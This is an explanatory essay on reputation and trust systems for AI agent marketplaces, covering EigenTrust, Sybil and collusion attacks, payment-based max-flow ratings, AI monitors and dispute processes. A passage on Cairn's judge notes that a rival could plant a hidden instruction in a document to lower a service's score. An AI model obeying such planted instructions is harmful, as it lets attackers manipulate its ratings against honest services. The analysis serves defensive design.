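Each peer *i* first rates every peer *j* it has dealt with. The rating is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones, or zero if that difference is negative. Peer *i* then divides each rating by the sum of all its ratings to get *cᵢⱼ*, the share of its trust that goes to *j*. Every peer's shares add up to 1, so a dishonest peer can't give an accomplice unlimited trust by inflating its rating.

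The rest of the calculation runs in rounds. In each round, every peer passes its trust on to others according to those shares, except that a fraction *a* of all trust goes to the pre-trusted peers, a few participants whom the system trusts from the start. Peer *j*'s new trust value is

*tⱼ* = (1 − *a*)(*c₁ⱼt₁* + *c₂ⱼt₂* + …) + *apⱼ*,

where *pⱼ* is *j*'s share of the starting trust, which is zero unless *j* is pre-trusted. A peer that trusts nobody passes everything to the pre-trusted peers. The rounds continue until the values settle. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in much the same way.

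Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, buy services from one another, and only A is pre-trusted. A has had nine good dealings and one bad with B, three good and one bad with C, and one good and four bad with D. Its ratings are therefore 8, 2 and 0, so it gives 80% of its trust to B and 20% to C. B gives 90% of its trust to A and 10% to C. C and D collude and give all their trust to each other. Let *a* be 20%.

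A starts with all the trust. In the first round, 20% returns to A, 64% goes to B and 16% goes to C. In the second round, C passes 12.8% of the total to D, which cheated A in four out of five dealings.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 64.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 12.8% | 8.3% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 6.7% |
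| 4 | 50.4% | 18.7% | 13.4% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 23.2% | 19.7% | 18.7% |
| Final | 37.1% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 17.4% |

C and D end up with 39.2% of all trust between them. If they had rated nobody, C would have 11.4% and D would have none. In general, a group whose members give trust only to each other ends up with (1 − *a*)/*a* times the trust that outsiders direct to it. Here the multiplier is 4, and A and B direct 9.8% of all trust to C in each round once the values settle.

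Fifty more accomplices wouldn't increase the group's total, because they would only divide the same trust among more names. Raising *a* to 50% would reduce the multiplier to 1 and the total to 14.6%. With no pre-trusted peers at all, trust would flow to C in every round and never come back, so C and D would eventually hold all of it. But a higher *a* makes the scores depend more on who is pre-trusted and less on anyone's experience. At 50%, A would hold 61% of all trust.

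### What the simulated attackers achieved

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on small simulated networks. Most had 63 honest peers, including three that were pre-trusted. Honest peers supplied a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

EigenTrust kept bad files to about 10% of downloads, even when most peers were malicious and always supplied bad files. Malicious peers did no better by forming a ring and rating one another. When 40% of peers belonged to such a ring, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it.

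Cheats had more success if they sometimes behaved well. In a network with 53 honest peers and 20 cheats, the cheats did the most harm by supplying good files half the time, and 28% of downloads were then bad. They could do even better by splitting into two teams, as C and D do in the example. One team supplied only good files and gave the trust it earned to the other, which supplied only bad ones. With this split, the cheats had to supply about 400 good files to cause 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each cheat supplied both good and bad files.

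Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't deal with a peer that hides a virus in one file out of every hundred. The equivalent for agents would be an operator that delivers 99 honest tables at 3 cents each and then cheats on a $3,000 contract. Its client would still rate it at 98, which is 99 satisfactory transactions minus one unsatisfactory one.

How clients use the scores also affects how work is distributed. In a network of 20 honest peers that always downloaded from the highest-scoring source available, one peer was on course to supply almost all downloads, and it was a different peer in each run. When the peers instead chose sources with probability proportional to their trust, the busiest supplied 8% of downloads. Client agents that always pick the top score could likewise end up giving most of their business to whichever service got lucky early on.

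### Known cheats and strangers look the same

A has had four bad dealings with D, but it rates D zero, the same as an agent it has never met. D therefore gains nothing by switching to a new identity, just as under Sporas.

But the warning disappears as well. A can withhold its own trust from D, but can't reduce the trust that D gets from C. D ends up with 17.4% of the trust, while an honest newcomer has none. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that each peer could average the overall scores with its own ratings. With equal weights, A would still give D a score of 8.7%, and D's score would not change for the bank's agent, which has never dealt with D.

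To give newcomers a chance, the simulated peers picked a source with zero trust 10% of the time. This makes whitewashing possible again, because an operator can register thousands of identities, have each one cheat once, and then discard it. If 50 honest newcomers share that 10% with 4,950 of these identities, the honest ones get 1% of it, or one download in a thousand. Kamvar and colleagues recommend making people solve a CAPTCHA to join, but a registry for agents can't use one.

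### Who chooses the pre-trusted peers?

The same ratings can produce very different scores, depending on who is pre-trusted. If B were pre-trusted in the example instead of A, B would come first with 37.1% and A would have 26.7%. If C were pre-trusted instead, C would have 55.6%, D would have 44.4%, and the two honest agents would have 0%.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, who have little reason to damage it. They leave other selection methods to future research. In an open registry, whoever chose these peers would have great power over which services got business, and operators would pay a lot to be chosen.

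EigenTrust can also penalize honest agents, because its scores are shares of a fixed total and an honest agent's score can fall when another agent does well. The scores are also hard to interpret, since two agents with equal scores might both be excellent or both be mediocre. Marcianò (2022), in *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, criticizes EigenTrust for flattening every agent's score, including those of honest agents, and proposes starting from "pre-untrusted" agents instead. These are pairs that give each other high and similar ratings while everyone else rates them poorly.

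Marcianò demonstrates this test on an invented community of 12 agents, where it finds two colluding pairs. The test needs the poor ratings from everyone else, because three honest agents in the example also rate one another highly. But two honest start-ups that mostly buy from each other, and that few others have heard of, could look just like a colluding pair.

### Why a score can't treat all identities alike

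A system might need no pre-trusted peers if it could tell which identities belonged to the same party. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that this is practically impossible in a large network without a central authority. If a system knows other parties only through their messages, the only direct way to establish that two identities belong to different parties is to give them a task that one party couldn't do alone. Someone with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pose as 100 participants. If the system doesn't test everyone at the same time, this limit disappears, because an attacker can use the same computer to pass the test under one identity after another.

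Letting members vouch for newcomers does little to keep out Sybil identities. If a newcomer needs *q* members to vouch for it, an attacker who already has *q* identities inside can vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the weakest computer can get several identities accepted if members test newcomers at different times. For example, if there are 1,000 honest members and a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 accepted.

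Douceur concludes that such tests can work only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at once, and more participants vouch for each newcomer than there are dishonest participants. Agents are even further from meeting these conditions than the computers Douceur had in mind, because an operator can rent a thousand times more computing power for an hour.

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric formula for combining ratings can stop Sybil identities from giving an advantage. Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves it unchanged, so that only the pattern of ratings matters.

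The proof relies on an attacker being able to copy the whole network. Suppose D registers four new identities, A′, B′, C′ and D′, and has them rate one another exactly as A, B, C and D do. The two halves of the network now have the same pattern, so a symmetric formula has to give A′ the same score as A. If A has the top score, D now owns an identity that shares it. The only way to prevent this is to give everyone the same score, which would be useless. According to *Incentives in online systems II* (Loiseau, 2016), a symmetric ranking remains open to manipulation even if the attacker can add only one identity.

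EigenTrust defeats the copying trick because A is pre-trusted and A′ is not, so no trust reaches the copy. But an asymmetric formula can still be manipulated, as when C and D rate only each other.

### Scores from one client's point of view

Each client can calculate its own scores, starting from the parties it already trusts, instead of relying on pre-trusted peers that someone else picked. One way is to treat each trust rating as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. An agent's max-flow score is the most water that could flow to it from the client through all the pipes at once.

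Suppose honest agents have placed 3 units of trust in one of an attacker's identities and 1 unit in another. Trust from the client can reach the attacker's identities, including the fake ones, only through those two links, so none of them can score more than 4. The attacker can't raise this limit by adding a million identities and assigning any amount of trust among them. The proof that max-flow scores resist Sybils relies on this limit, which holds even if no one detects which identities are fake.

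Yu, Kaminsky and Gibbons used the same idea in SybilGuard, a defence based on social networks. Cheats can easily create identities but find it harder to form trusting relationships with honest people, so few links connect the fake identities to honest ones. Agents have no such relationships, and a link that represents a 3-cent purchase is much easier to get.

Attackers can still improve their rank by lowering others' scores. Suppose a client places 4 units of trust in one service and 1 in its rival, and the service places 4 in the rival. Under max-flow, the service scores 4 and the rival scores 5. If the service withdraws its trust, the rival's score drops to 1 and the service ranks higher. Loiseau states that max-flow prevents attackers from raising their own scores but not from overtaking others. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021)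 states instead that max-flow prevents both. PathRank, which scores each agent by the best single path leading to it, also prevents both, because any agent whose best path runs through the attacker already ranks below the attacker.

### Many Sybils with modest scores

A bigger problem with max-flow is that it limits each fake identity's score but not how many can reach that limit. If the limit is 4, a hundred Sybils can all score 4, and a client that buys from any service with that score could pay all of them. Stannat and colleagues call this a parallel attack. The attacker does some honest work under one identity, then attaches any number of Sybils to it. In a serial attack, the attacker links the Sybils in a chain instead.

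Stannat and colleagues correct a well-known 2011 result by Seuken and Parkes. Suppose J has worked for a client, and a stranger, K, then works for J. If the client accepts indirect evidence, K should get some credit. But J can also invent an identity, S, and report that S did the same work. S differs from K only in name, so the client has to give S the same credit. Seuken and Parkes concluded that J benefits without doing any work. Stannat and colleagues point out that J had to do real work for the client first, and Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction. J's gain becomes unlimited only if J can keep adding Sybils without reducing the credit of the earlier ones, as it can under max-flow.

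Stannat and colleagues then prove that several conditions together keep the Sybils' total score in proportion to the attacker's honest work. One is that all the Sybils attached to the same identity together get no more credit than a single Sybil would. Many scores that pass trust around a network, such as PageRank, meet this condition. It also limits honest agents, because if a reputable client discovers fifty good new services, they have to share the credit that one would have received.

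Limiting the total score doesn't necessarily limit what an attacker can take. Stannat and colleagues note that PageRank scores calculated from one party's viewpoint never add up to more than 1, yet attackers can use them to obtain unlimited work. How much attackers gain depends on how clients use scores to decide what to buy. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a protocol that directly limits the damage each malicious user can do. But if identities are free, one operator can create a thousand malicious users, so even a small limit for each can add up to a large loss.

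### Anduin: ratings based on payments

*Anduin*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Circle, applies max-flow to x402 payments. Circle issues USDC, the digital dollar that most of these payments use. Post, Shah and Mislove had already proposed a similar system, Bazaar, which applies max-flow to past successful sales to assess whether a purchase from an online seller is too risky. Anduin instead ranks services that a buyer has never used.

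Suppose the bank's agent already pays a company-lookup service. Anduin identifies the lookup service's other customers, which it calls co-users, and checks which other services they pay. If a co-user pays the newer extraction service, trust can flow from the bank's agent to the lookup service, then to the co-user, and then to the extraction service. The amounts paid determine how much trust each step can carry.

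The extraction service's operator can fake some of these steps by moving money between its own wallets, which costs only a transaction fee. But it can't make the bank's agent pay anyone, and it can't recover what it pays the lookup service.

Simpler rankings don't account for this difference. The standard method, collaborative filtering, counts how many co-users pay a service. The operator can create a fake co-user with two tiny payments, one to the lookup service and one to its own service. If the ranking adds up how much co-users spend, a single fake co-user is enough, because the operator can use it to pay its own service any amount and get the money back.

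#### Three ways to measure the flow

Suppose the bank's agent has paid the lookup service $4. One co-user has paid $8 to the lookup service and $8 to the extraction service. Another has paid $1 to each. Anduin's three ratings treat this evidence differently:

- The plain max-flow rating is 4, because all the trust has to pass through the $4 that the bank's agent itself spent.
- The summed rating is 5. Each co-user gets its own copy of the $4, so the first contributes 4 and the second contributes 1.
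- The amplified rating is 8. It pools the two copies into $8, and the co-user who spent more can use all of it.

The plain rating has the tightest limit, since no service can score more than the buyer has spent in total. But it produced ties between services for 78% of buyers. The other two ratings separate services better.

With all three, an operator that wants a rating of $100 has to pay at least $100 to services the buyer already uses. All the trust that reaches the operator passes from those services to the operator's fake co-users, and each link between the two groups carries no more trust than the payment behind it. Spreading the $100 over a thousand Sybils doesn't increase the total.

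The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already pays. An operator could violate this assumption by running a cheap, honest lookup service for a few months, then using it to promote a fraudulent extraction service. The fake co-users would be paying their own operator, so the promotion would cost little more than transaction fees.

The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect real service. This assumption is weak for x402, where buyers usually pay before they see the goods. Anduin cannot tell a victim's payment from a satisfied customer's, so each victim who is a co-user makes the attacker look better to the next buyer. Repeat purchases would be stronger evidence of satisfaction, but 51.1% of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment.

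#### How well the ratings worked

The Circle researchers collected 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between March 23 and August 26, 2026. The median payment was 1 cent. They calculated ratings from the 90 days up to June 21 and checked whether these predicted which new provider each buyer paid next, from a list averaging 381 candidates. They then calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to put a new service at or near the top of every buyer's list.

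| Ranking method | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place with all buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-users' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain max-flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

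The amplified rating was about as accurate as collaborative filtering, and reaching first place cost an attacker 23 times as much. The advantage shrinks to 11 times if buyers consider the top 25 services instead of only the first. The Circle researchers report a slightly higher accuracy of 23.6% for a version of the amplified rating that uses the logarithm of spending, but the attack costs come from a version that uses dollars plus fees.

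These results cover only 813 buyers, 0.6% of the 136,646 who were active in the 90 days. Most of the others made no payments in the following month, so there was no choice to predict. Among the 813, the 79 biggest spenders accounted for 91% of the money. Correctly predicting a buyer's next choice doesn't show that the chosen service is good, because buyers can be wrong or copy other buyers.

The reported attack costs may also be too high. In the version tested, each payment counts for its value plus a 1.7-cent fee, and the attacker's cost includes that fee. But x402's facilitators often pay transaction fees themselves, in which case an attacker making 1-cent payments would get 2.7 cents of influence for each cent it spent. The Circle researchers report that their results don't depend much on the exact fee, but this doesn't address who pays it. Counting only the payment's value would avoid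 the problem with almost no loss of accuracy, since the amplified rating then ranked the right provider first for 22.5% of buyers.

Another version counted the distinct days on which a buyer paid a provider. It was the most accurate, at 25.5%, and an attacker would have to spread its payments over many days. The researchers don't give an attack cost for it because they had no good way to price the waiting.

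Anduin can't help a buyer that has never paid anyone, since there are no routes to follow. The researchers suggest starting with a curated list of services, which again raises the question of who chooses them. A new service also has no rating until one of the buyer's co-users tries it. If several agents share a wallet, their combined purchases connect services that may have nothing in common.

### AgentValve: from ratings to spending limits

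The largest buyer in Anduin's test had spent $12,612. Getting to the top of that buyer's list would cost $291 under the amplified rating, compared with $1.86 under collaborative filtering. Spending $291 would still be worthwhile for an operator who hopes to steal $3,000.

*AgentValve* deals with this by turning trust into a limit on payments. Each trust link in its network has a capacity in dollars. A smart contract allows a payment only if links with enough spare capacity lead from the payer to the payee, and it reserves that capacity until someone settles the outcome. The capacity then becomes available again if the payer reports a good or neutral experience, but is permanently removed if the payer reports a bad one.

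Suppose honest agents have two links to an operator's identities, each with a capacity of $10. Honest clients then can't have more than $20 at risk with that operator at any time, however many identities it creates and whatever capacity it sets between those identities. This also stops the parallel attack, because a hundred Sybils would share the same $20. In tests based on eight months of Ethereum transactions and on artificial data, losses stayed within the limit even with 10,000 Sybils.

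The limit depends on a set of honest "TrustRoots", which serve the same role as EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. They provide the first links, and a new service can pay one of them for its initial capacity. Because many raters on ERC-8004 may be Sybils, some trusted starting point seems hard to avoid. Approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $3,000 contract but not for a 3-cent extraction.

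Dishonest buyers can also attack AgentValve by paying an honest service and falsely reporting bad work, which destroys capacity that honest agents need. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the number of links between payer and payee. If the maximum is *H* links, each dollar that attackers pay to honest agents can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents. With a maximum of four links, $100 in payments could destroy up to $300 of capacity. The researchers designed attacks that reached this limit, so honest services could lose substantial business over work they had done properly.

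## False penalties: errors, slander and ways to contest them

Honest services can also lose business without anyone lying about them. A monitor can rate good work as bad, a client can blame the wrong agent for a failure, and a network fault can make a reliable service look unreliable. In a registry these mistakes look just like slander, because each adds a bad report to an agent's record.

### Why an accurate monitor penalises mostly honest agents

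Suppose an automated monitor checks 10,000 jobs in a market, and 0.5% of them involve misconduct. The monitor flags 90% of the dishonest jobs and 1% of the honest ones. On average, it flags 45 of the 50 dishonest jobs and 99.5 of the 9,950 honest ones. If every flag leads to a penalty, about 69% of penalties fall on honest agents.

This happens because honest jobs outnumber dishonest ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest jobs produces many false flags. If 5% of jobs were dishonest, only 17% of the same monitor's penalties would be false. The share of false penalties therefore rises as agents behave better.

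A second check on the flagged jobs can remove nearly all of these mistakes, but only if it makes different errors from the first. The table assumes the second check also catches 90% of misconduct. In the last column, the second check repeats half of the first monitor's false alarms, which could happen if both used the same model and misread the same scanned tables.

| | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks with shared errors |
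|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dishonest jobs penalised | 45 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Honest jobs penalised | 99.5 | 1.0 | 49.8 |
| Share of penalties that are false | 69% | 2.4% | 55% |
| Dishonest jobs missed | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The second check lets more misconduct go unpunished. It needn't cost much, because only about 145 of the 10,000 jobs need it. Even if it cost 69 times as much per job as the first check, the total bill would only double, so a market could afford to rerun flagged jobs on a different model or have a person review some of them.

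Rare errors add up for busy agents. If a registry removes an agent after one flag, an honest agent has a 37% chance of staying registered through 100 jobs. If removal requires a job to fail two independent checks, the agent has the same chance of staying registered through 10,000 jobs, which a popular service could finish in under twenty minutes. A penalty should therefore depend on how often an agent's jobs fail both checks rather than on whether one ever has.

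The monitor will often be another AI model. Cairn, the rating service for agents, can have a small model rate each tool call after reading the call and an excerpt of the result. Chard and colleagues had a second model re-rate 3,306 social media comments that another model had rated. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.85. They agreed almost perfectly on very good and very bad comments, but when the evidence was mixed, they differed by an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disputes are likely to be about these mixed cases. Agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are right, since both models may make the same mistakes.

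Cairn's judge also gives the lowest possible score to content that contains instructions aimed at the agent reading it. Such instructions are a common way to hijack AI agents, so the precaution is sensible, but it could penalize an extraction service that accurately copies one from a customer's document. A rival could even send the service a document with a hidden instruction to lower its score.

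### Blaming the wrong agent in a chain

Suppose the bank's agent passes the extracted figures to a checking service, and then to a third service that writes a credit report. If the report is wrong, the bank's agent has to decide which of the three services to complain about.

AI models cannot yet reliably identify which agent caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the step where the error occurred.

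Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, did better by giving the models more evidence. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems, with every instruction, message and tool call included. The best method, which could also rerun the system to test possible causes, identified the responsible component in 67% of cases and the decisive step in 33%. Without the correct answer to the original task, those figures fell to 61% and 28%. The models in these tests, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are old, and current ones would probably do better.

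Better models can't make up for missing evidence, though. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of 184 earlier cases, nobody could reliably assign blame from the agents' outputs alone. A client usually sees only the outputs of a service it hires. Even with full records, experts who labelled the 220 failures did not always agree at first on which agent was responsible. Their agreement was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

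Some of the disagreement is about what blame means. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent fails to catch it, Chen and colleagues blame the later agent, provided checking was its job. This makes sense for a developer who wants to know what to repair. In a registry, it would penalise the checking service and leave a clean record for the service that invented the fact. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest action whose correction would have prevented the failure, which would usually be the invention. A registry has reason to record both the first service's dishonesty and the second's poor checking.

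Wang and colleagues also report that AI investigators tend to blame minor mistakes, such as formatting errors, that later steps could have corrected. Accuracy also drops as records get longer. In the data from 127 systems, accuracy in finding the decisive step averaged about 15% for ten-step records and fell to almost zero near 100 steps. Their method maps which steps depend on which, then estimates how correcting each suspect step would have changed the result. It improved accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods, but it requires the right answer as an input, and the bank's agent didn't have that answer because it was paying to get it.

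A registry could avoid choosing by penalising everyone in the chain. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar of Ericsson, 2026) simulated a milder version for telephone networks. When a tool loses trust, tools that depend on it lose half as much, and tools that depend on those lose a quarter as much. This caught 91.7% of the tools whose work had suffered, but 31.7% of the tools it restricted were still working properly. That may be acceptable in a telephone network, where a missed fault can cut off subscribers, but in a market each mistaken restriction sends an honest service's customers to its competitors.

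### Blame inside a group

The problem is harder when several agents work on the same answer. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which ten agents answer the same question and a system combines their proposals. It points out that older reputation systems rate the outcome of a transaction between two parties, whereas an outsider to a debate sees only the combined answer. One bad agent could then lower the scores of nine good ones, or keep a good score because of their work.

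Their system, also called MiniRep, evaluates each agent's proposal before combining the proposals. It measures how well the proposal agrees with the others, uses a small language model to estimate whether it is correct, and checks for signs of manipulation. Agreement between agents that run on the same model doesn't count as independent support. A suspicious proposal loses influence at once, however good the agent's past record, and the agent stays restricted for the next three tasks.

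On competition mathematics problems, with three of the ten agents corrupted, MiniRep's combined answers were right 62% of the time, against 54% for the best alternative. With no attackers, it scored 7.5 points above the best alternative in mathematics but 1.75 points below it in programming. These figures measure the accuracy of the group's answers, not whether the system blamed the right agents. Agreement with other agents counts in an agent's favour, so an honest agent could suffer if it answers correctly while seven others make the same mistake.

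MiniRep also needs every agent's proposal and the name of the model each agent uses. The manager of a group can provide both, but a client that buys only the finished answer can't. It would be fairer for that client to rate the seller, and for the seller to divide the blame among its suppliers.

### Outages

A service that handles ten requests a second will fail 6,000 times if its hosting company goes down for ten minutes. If every failure produces an automatic complaint, the older extraction service's score falls from 97.1% to 5.4%.

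A registry can often detect a hosting outage because unrelated agents on the same host will fail within the same few minutes. It could then count the outage against the service's reliability but not against its honesty or accuracy. The outage should still affect reliability because the operator chose the host and some clients need a service that never goes down. The operator's word shouldn't be enough to excuse a failure, because dishonest operators would then blame their failures on outages.

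### Slander in the Cairn simulations

Competing operators have a reason to slander one another. Sharma and colleagues concede that companies in their system would gain by exaggerating faults in competitors' tools, and that the system has no real-time defence against this. Prost cites an analysis of four years of data from Steemit, a blockchain-based social network, which found a significant number of bots voting down other people's content. Software can therefore produce negative ratings in bulk, though the bots' motives may have had nothing to do with competition. An agent may also file false complaints in retaliation, as eBay sellers did.

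In each round of Chard and colleagues' simulations of Cairn, an agent looks up scores, picks another agent, gives it a task and rates the result. The agents behaved in one of six ways:

| Behaviour | Work for others | Ratings of others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correct | Truthful |
| Faulty | Correct with a fixed probability | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | Zero for everyone |
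| Colluder | Correct only for its own group | Full marks inside the group, zero outside |
| Camouflage | Correct at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

The scores exposed 95% of camouflaged agents within the simulated period, on average over 100 runs. They exposed the rest when the simulation ran longer. Colluding groups were easy to detect as long as they were a minority and agents chose partners at random.

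The scores held up until there were nearly as many slanderers as honest raters, then failed suddenly. The shrinkage in Cairn's formula helps explain why. It never moves a score across 50%, so an agent scores below 50% exactly when complaints outweigh praise. If everyone rates equally often, a perfect agent with many reports scores about 60% when 40% of raters are slanderers, and about 45% when 55% are. Every honest agent therefore falls below 50% at about the same share of slanderers.

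Even a small share of slanderers can do harm if clients demand high scores. A client that requires at least 95% would reject a perfect agent once slanderers write more than 5% of the reports. So a reputation system can withstand a large minority of slanderers only if clients accept scores not far above 50%, which few would want to do in a market where good services reach 97%.

### When nobody hires the accused

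Chard and colleagues also varied how agents chose whom to hire. They measured detection of liars with F1, which combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| How agents choose | F1 |
|---|---:|
| At random, ignoring scores | 1.00 |
| With probability in proportion to the score | 0.94 |
| Only agents with a score of at least 50% and enough evidence | 0.07 |

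With an F1 of 0.07, the strict rule caught fewer than 4% of the liars if every accusation it made was correct. The rule protects clients from agents with low scores, but once clients stop hiring an agent, they can no longer rate it, so the registry never collects enough evidence to convict it.

The same lack of evidence can trap an honest agent. Suppose one false complaint from a rival lowers a new service's score on Cairn to 45.8%. Under the strict rule nobody hires the service, so it can't earn the good reports that would clear it. As the complaint loses weight, the score rises toward 50% but never reaches it, so the service stays shut out for as long as all clients follow the rule.

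If clients instead choose in proportion to scores, the accused service still gets about one job in 19 in a market with nine other services that each score 90%. Two good reports are enough to bring its score back above 50%. But clients will also sometimes hire real cheats, so this method works best for jobs where little is at stake. A registry could instead pay for test jobs itself. A hundred extractions with known answers would cost $3, though the service must not be able to tell them from ordinary work.

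### Proof of purchase and limits on each rater

Requiring proof of payment stops complaints from people who never dealt with the agent, but it hardly deters a rival when the product costs 3 cents. A rival could push the older extraction service below 95% with eight false complaints, which would cost 24 cents in purchases and about 2 cents in fees on Base.

The proof a registry requires also determines which victims can complain. With x402's basic payment, the client pays first, so a client that received nothing can still prove that it paid. If the registry also required the seller to confirm delivery, that client could not report the failure. Better evidence would be the service's signature on a fingerprint of each table it delivers, so a rival could not invent a bad table and attribute it to the service. But to prove a mistake, the client might have to reveal the table and the original document,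 which a bank may not be free to do.

Limiting each rater's influence prevents anyone from ruining an agent's score with repeated complaints from one wallet, but it can also underweight the client with the most evidence. Suppose one large client buys 1,000 extractions and finds 400 of them wrong, while 30 small clients buy one each and are satisfied. Counting every report equally gives the service a score of 61%. Giving each client one vote raises it to 98.7%. If the registry counts up to ten reports' worth of evidence from each client, the score is 90%, which keeps the large client's warning visible.

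### One penalty per cause

A single mistake can set off several alarms. In Sharma and colleagues' simulated network, a faulty recommendation might depart from approved settings and also worsen service a few seconds later. Their system treats two alarms as one if they occur within 60 seconds of the same action and concern the same piece of equipment, and applies only the larger penalty. This reduced the share of tools that wrongly lost all trust from 4.1% to 1.8%.

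An agent registry should use the narrow definition of a cause. If it treated everything that followed from one decision as a single offence, an operator who decided to cheat 200 clients would receive only one penalty. Merging several alarms about one job protects honest agents without discarding anyone's complaint, but merging complaints from different victims would hide the number of victims.

### Putting a deposit behind an accusation

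A registry can also make accusers put something at risk. In Prost's design for scientific publishing, a critic stakes some of their own reputation and loses part of it if later evidence contradicts the criticism. Unfounded criticism carries a larger penalty than unfounded praise. The system destroys what the critic loses instead of giving it to the accused, so nobody gains by provoking false accusations.

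Prost's simulations suggest that deposits deter a lot of true criticism. Critics who weighed only average gains and losses criticised 87% of the clearly overrated papers they came across when locking up a stake cost nothing, but 42% when it cost 5% of the stake. The share of their criticisms that were correct rose from 75% to 92%. Very cautious critics criticised only 19% of overrated papers, and 13% when the penalty for being wrong doubled. Prost warns that criticism could become a privilege of established members, who can most easily absorb losses.

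In a further simulation, between 81% and 98% of honest criticisms remained unsettled, depending on the rules, because hardly anyone read the poor papers. Under the default rules, a criticised paper had had an average of 1.4 independent readers by the time the system tried to settle the criticism, compared with 79 for a praised paper. Critics then got their stake back but earned nothing for the risk. Agent markets have an advantage here because a registry can rerun an extraction for a few cents if the client can share the document.

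A deposit can deter honest complaints when sales are tiny. Suppose a complaint requires a $1 deposit, and the registry wrongly rejects 10% of true complaints. A client that lost 3 cents would lose an average of 10 cents more by complaining, so it will stay quiet. A rival that expects a false complaint to win it $50 of business will still pay the dollar. Deposits make more sense for accusations of fraud that could get an agent suspended. Ordinary ratings could stay free but carry less weight.

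### Paying for honest reports

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards raters without anyone having to establish the truth. The system uses each rater's report to predict what another rater will say, and rewards the first rater according to how accurate the prediction is.

Suppose a service is equally likely to be good, with 90% of its tables correct, or bad, with 50% correct. If a client reports a correct table, the system predicts a 75.7% chance that the next client will also report a correct one. If the client reports a wrong table, that chance is 56.7%. The system pays the first client $1 minus the squared error of the prediction, where the outcome is 1 if the next client reports a correct table and 0 otherwise.

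A client that received a wrong table believes the 56.7% figure, assuming other clients are honest. It can expect 75.4 cents if it tells the truth and 71.8 cents if it claims the table was correct. Telling the truth pays 3.6 cents more, even though most other clients will probably disagree with the complaint.

Prost notes that such schemes are vulnerable to raters who coordinate. In this example, honest clients earn about 80 cents each on average, but each would earn 94 cents if they all agreed to report correct tables regardless of what they received. Slanderers may also disregard the payment if ruining a competitor is worth more to them than the few cents they give up.

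Peer prediction can also discourage a true report of targeted fraud. Suppose a service treats 99 clients honestly and cheats one, and the victim knows this. The victim can be almost certain that the next client will report a correct table, so hiding the fraud earns the victim about 12 cents more than reporting it. The method is therefore better suited to collecting opinions about quality than accusations of dishonesty.

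### Penalties that start small

A registry can impose a provisional penalty while it investigates. Sharma and colleagues first place a suspect tool under closer monitoring. After at least 24 hours, it normally loses permission to make changes, and after at least four more, it loses all access. If its score recovers before the next step, that step doesn't happen. The delays give people a chance to notice that a brief fault caused the alarm.

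Without other limits, 24 hours is far too long for a fast agent. An extraction service that sells ten invented tables a second at 3 cents each could take in $25,920 in that time. The registry could limit an accused agent to 100 documents a day or require clients to pay through escrow. With the document limit alone, a dishonest service could steal at most $3 a day, while an honest one could still earn reports that help to clear it.

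A complaint should stay visible while it is being investigated, with a label showing that the agent disputes it. If a registry hid disputed complaints, dishonest operators would dispute every one.

### Appeals and corrections

ERC-8004 lets a rater withdraw a report and anyone reply to it, but it doesn't assign anyone to decide who is right. Consumer credit reporting in the United States offers a precedent for a formal dispute process. A person who disputes an entry can make the credit bureau investigate for free, usually within 30 days. The bureau checks with the lender that supplied the information and must correct or delete anything it can't verify. If the person still disagrees, they can add a short statement to the file.

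In December 2012, the Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 people who had checked their credit reports with expert help. Of these, 26% disputed at least one potentially serious error, and 21% got at least one bureau to change a report. The changes altered the credit scores of 13% of participants and moved 5% into a better risk category, which can mean cheaper loans. When the Commission later followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes, 84 still believed that some of the information was wrong, and half of those planned to give up their disputes.

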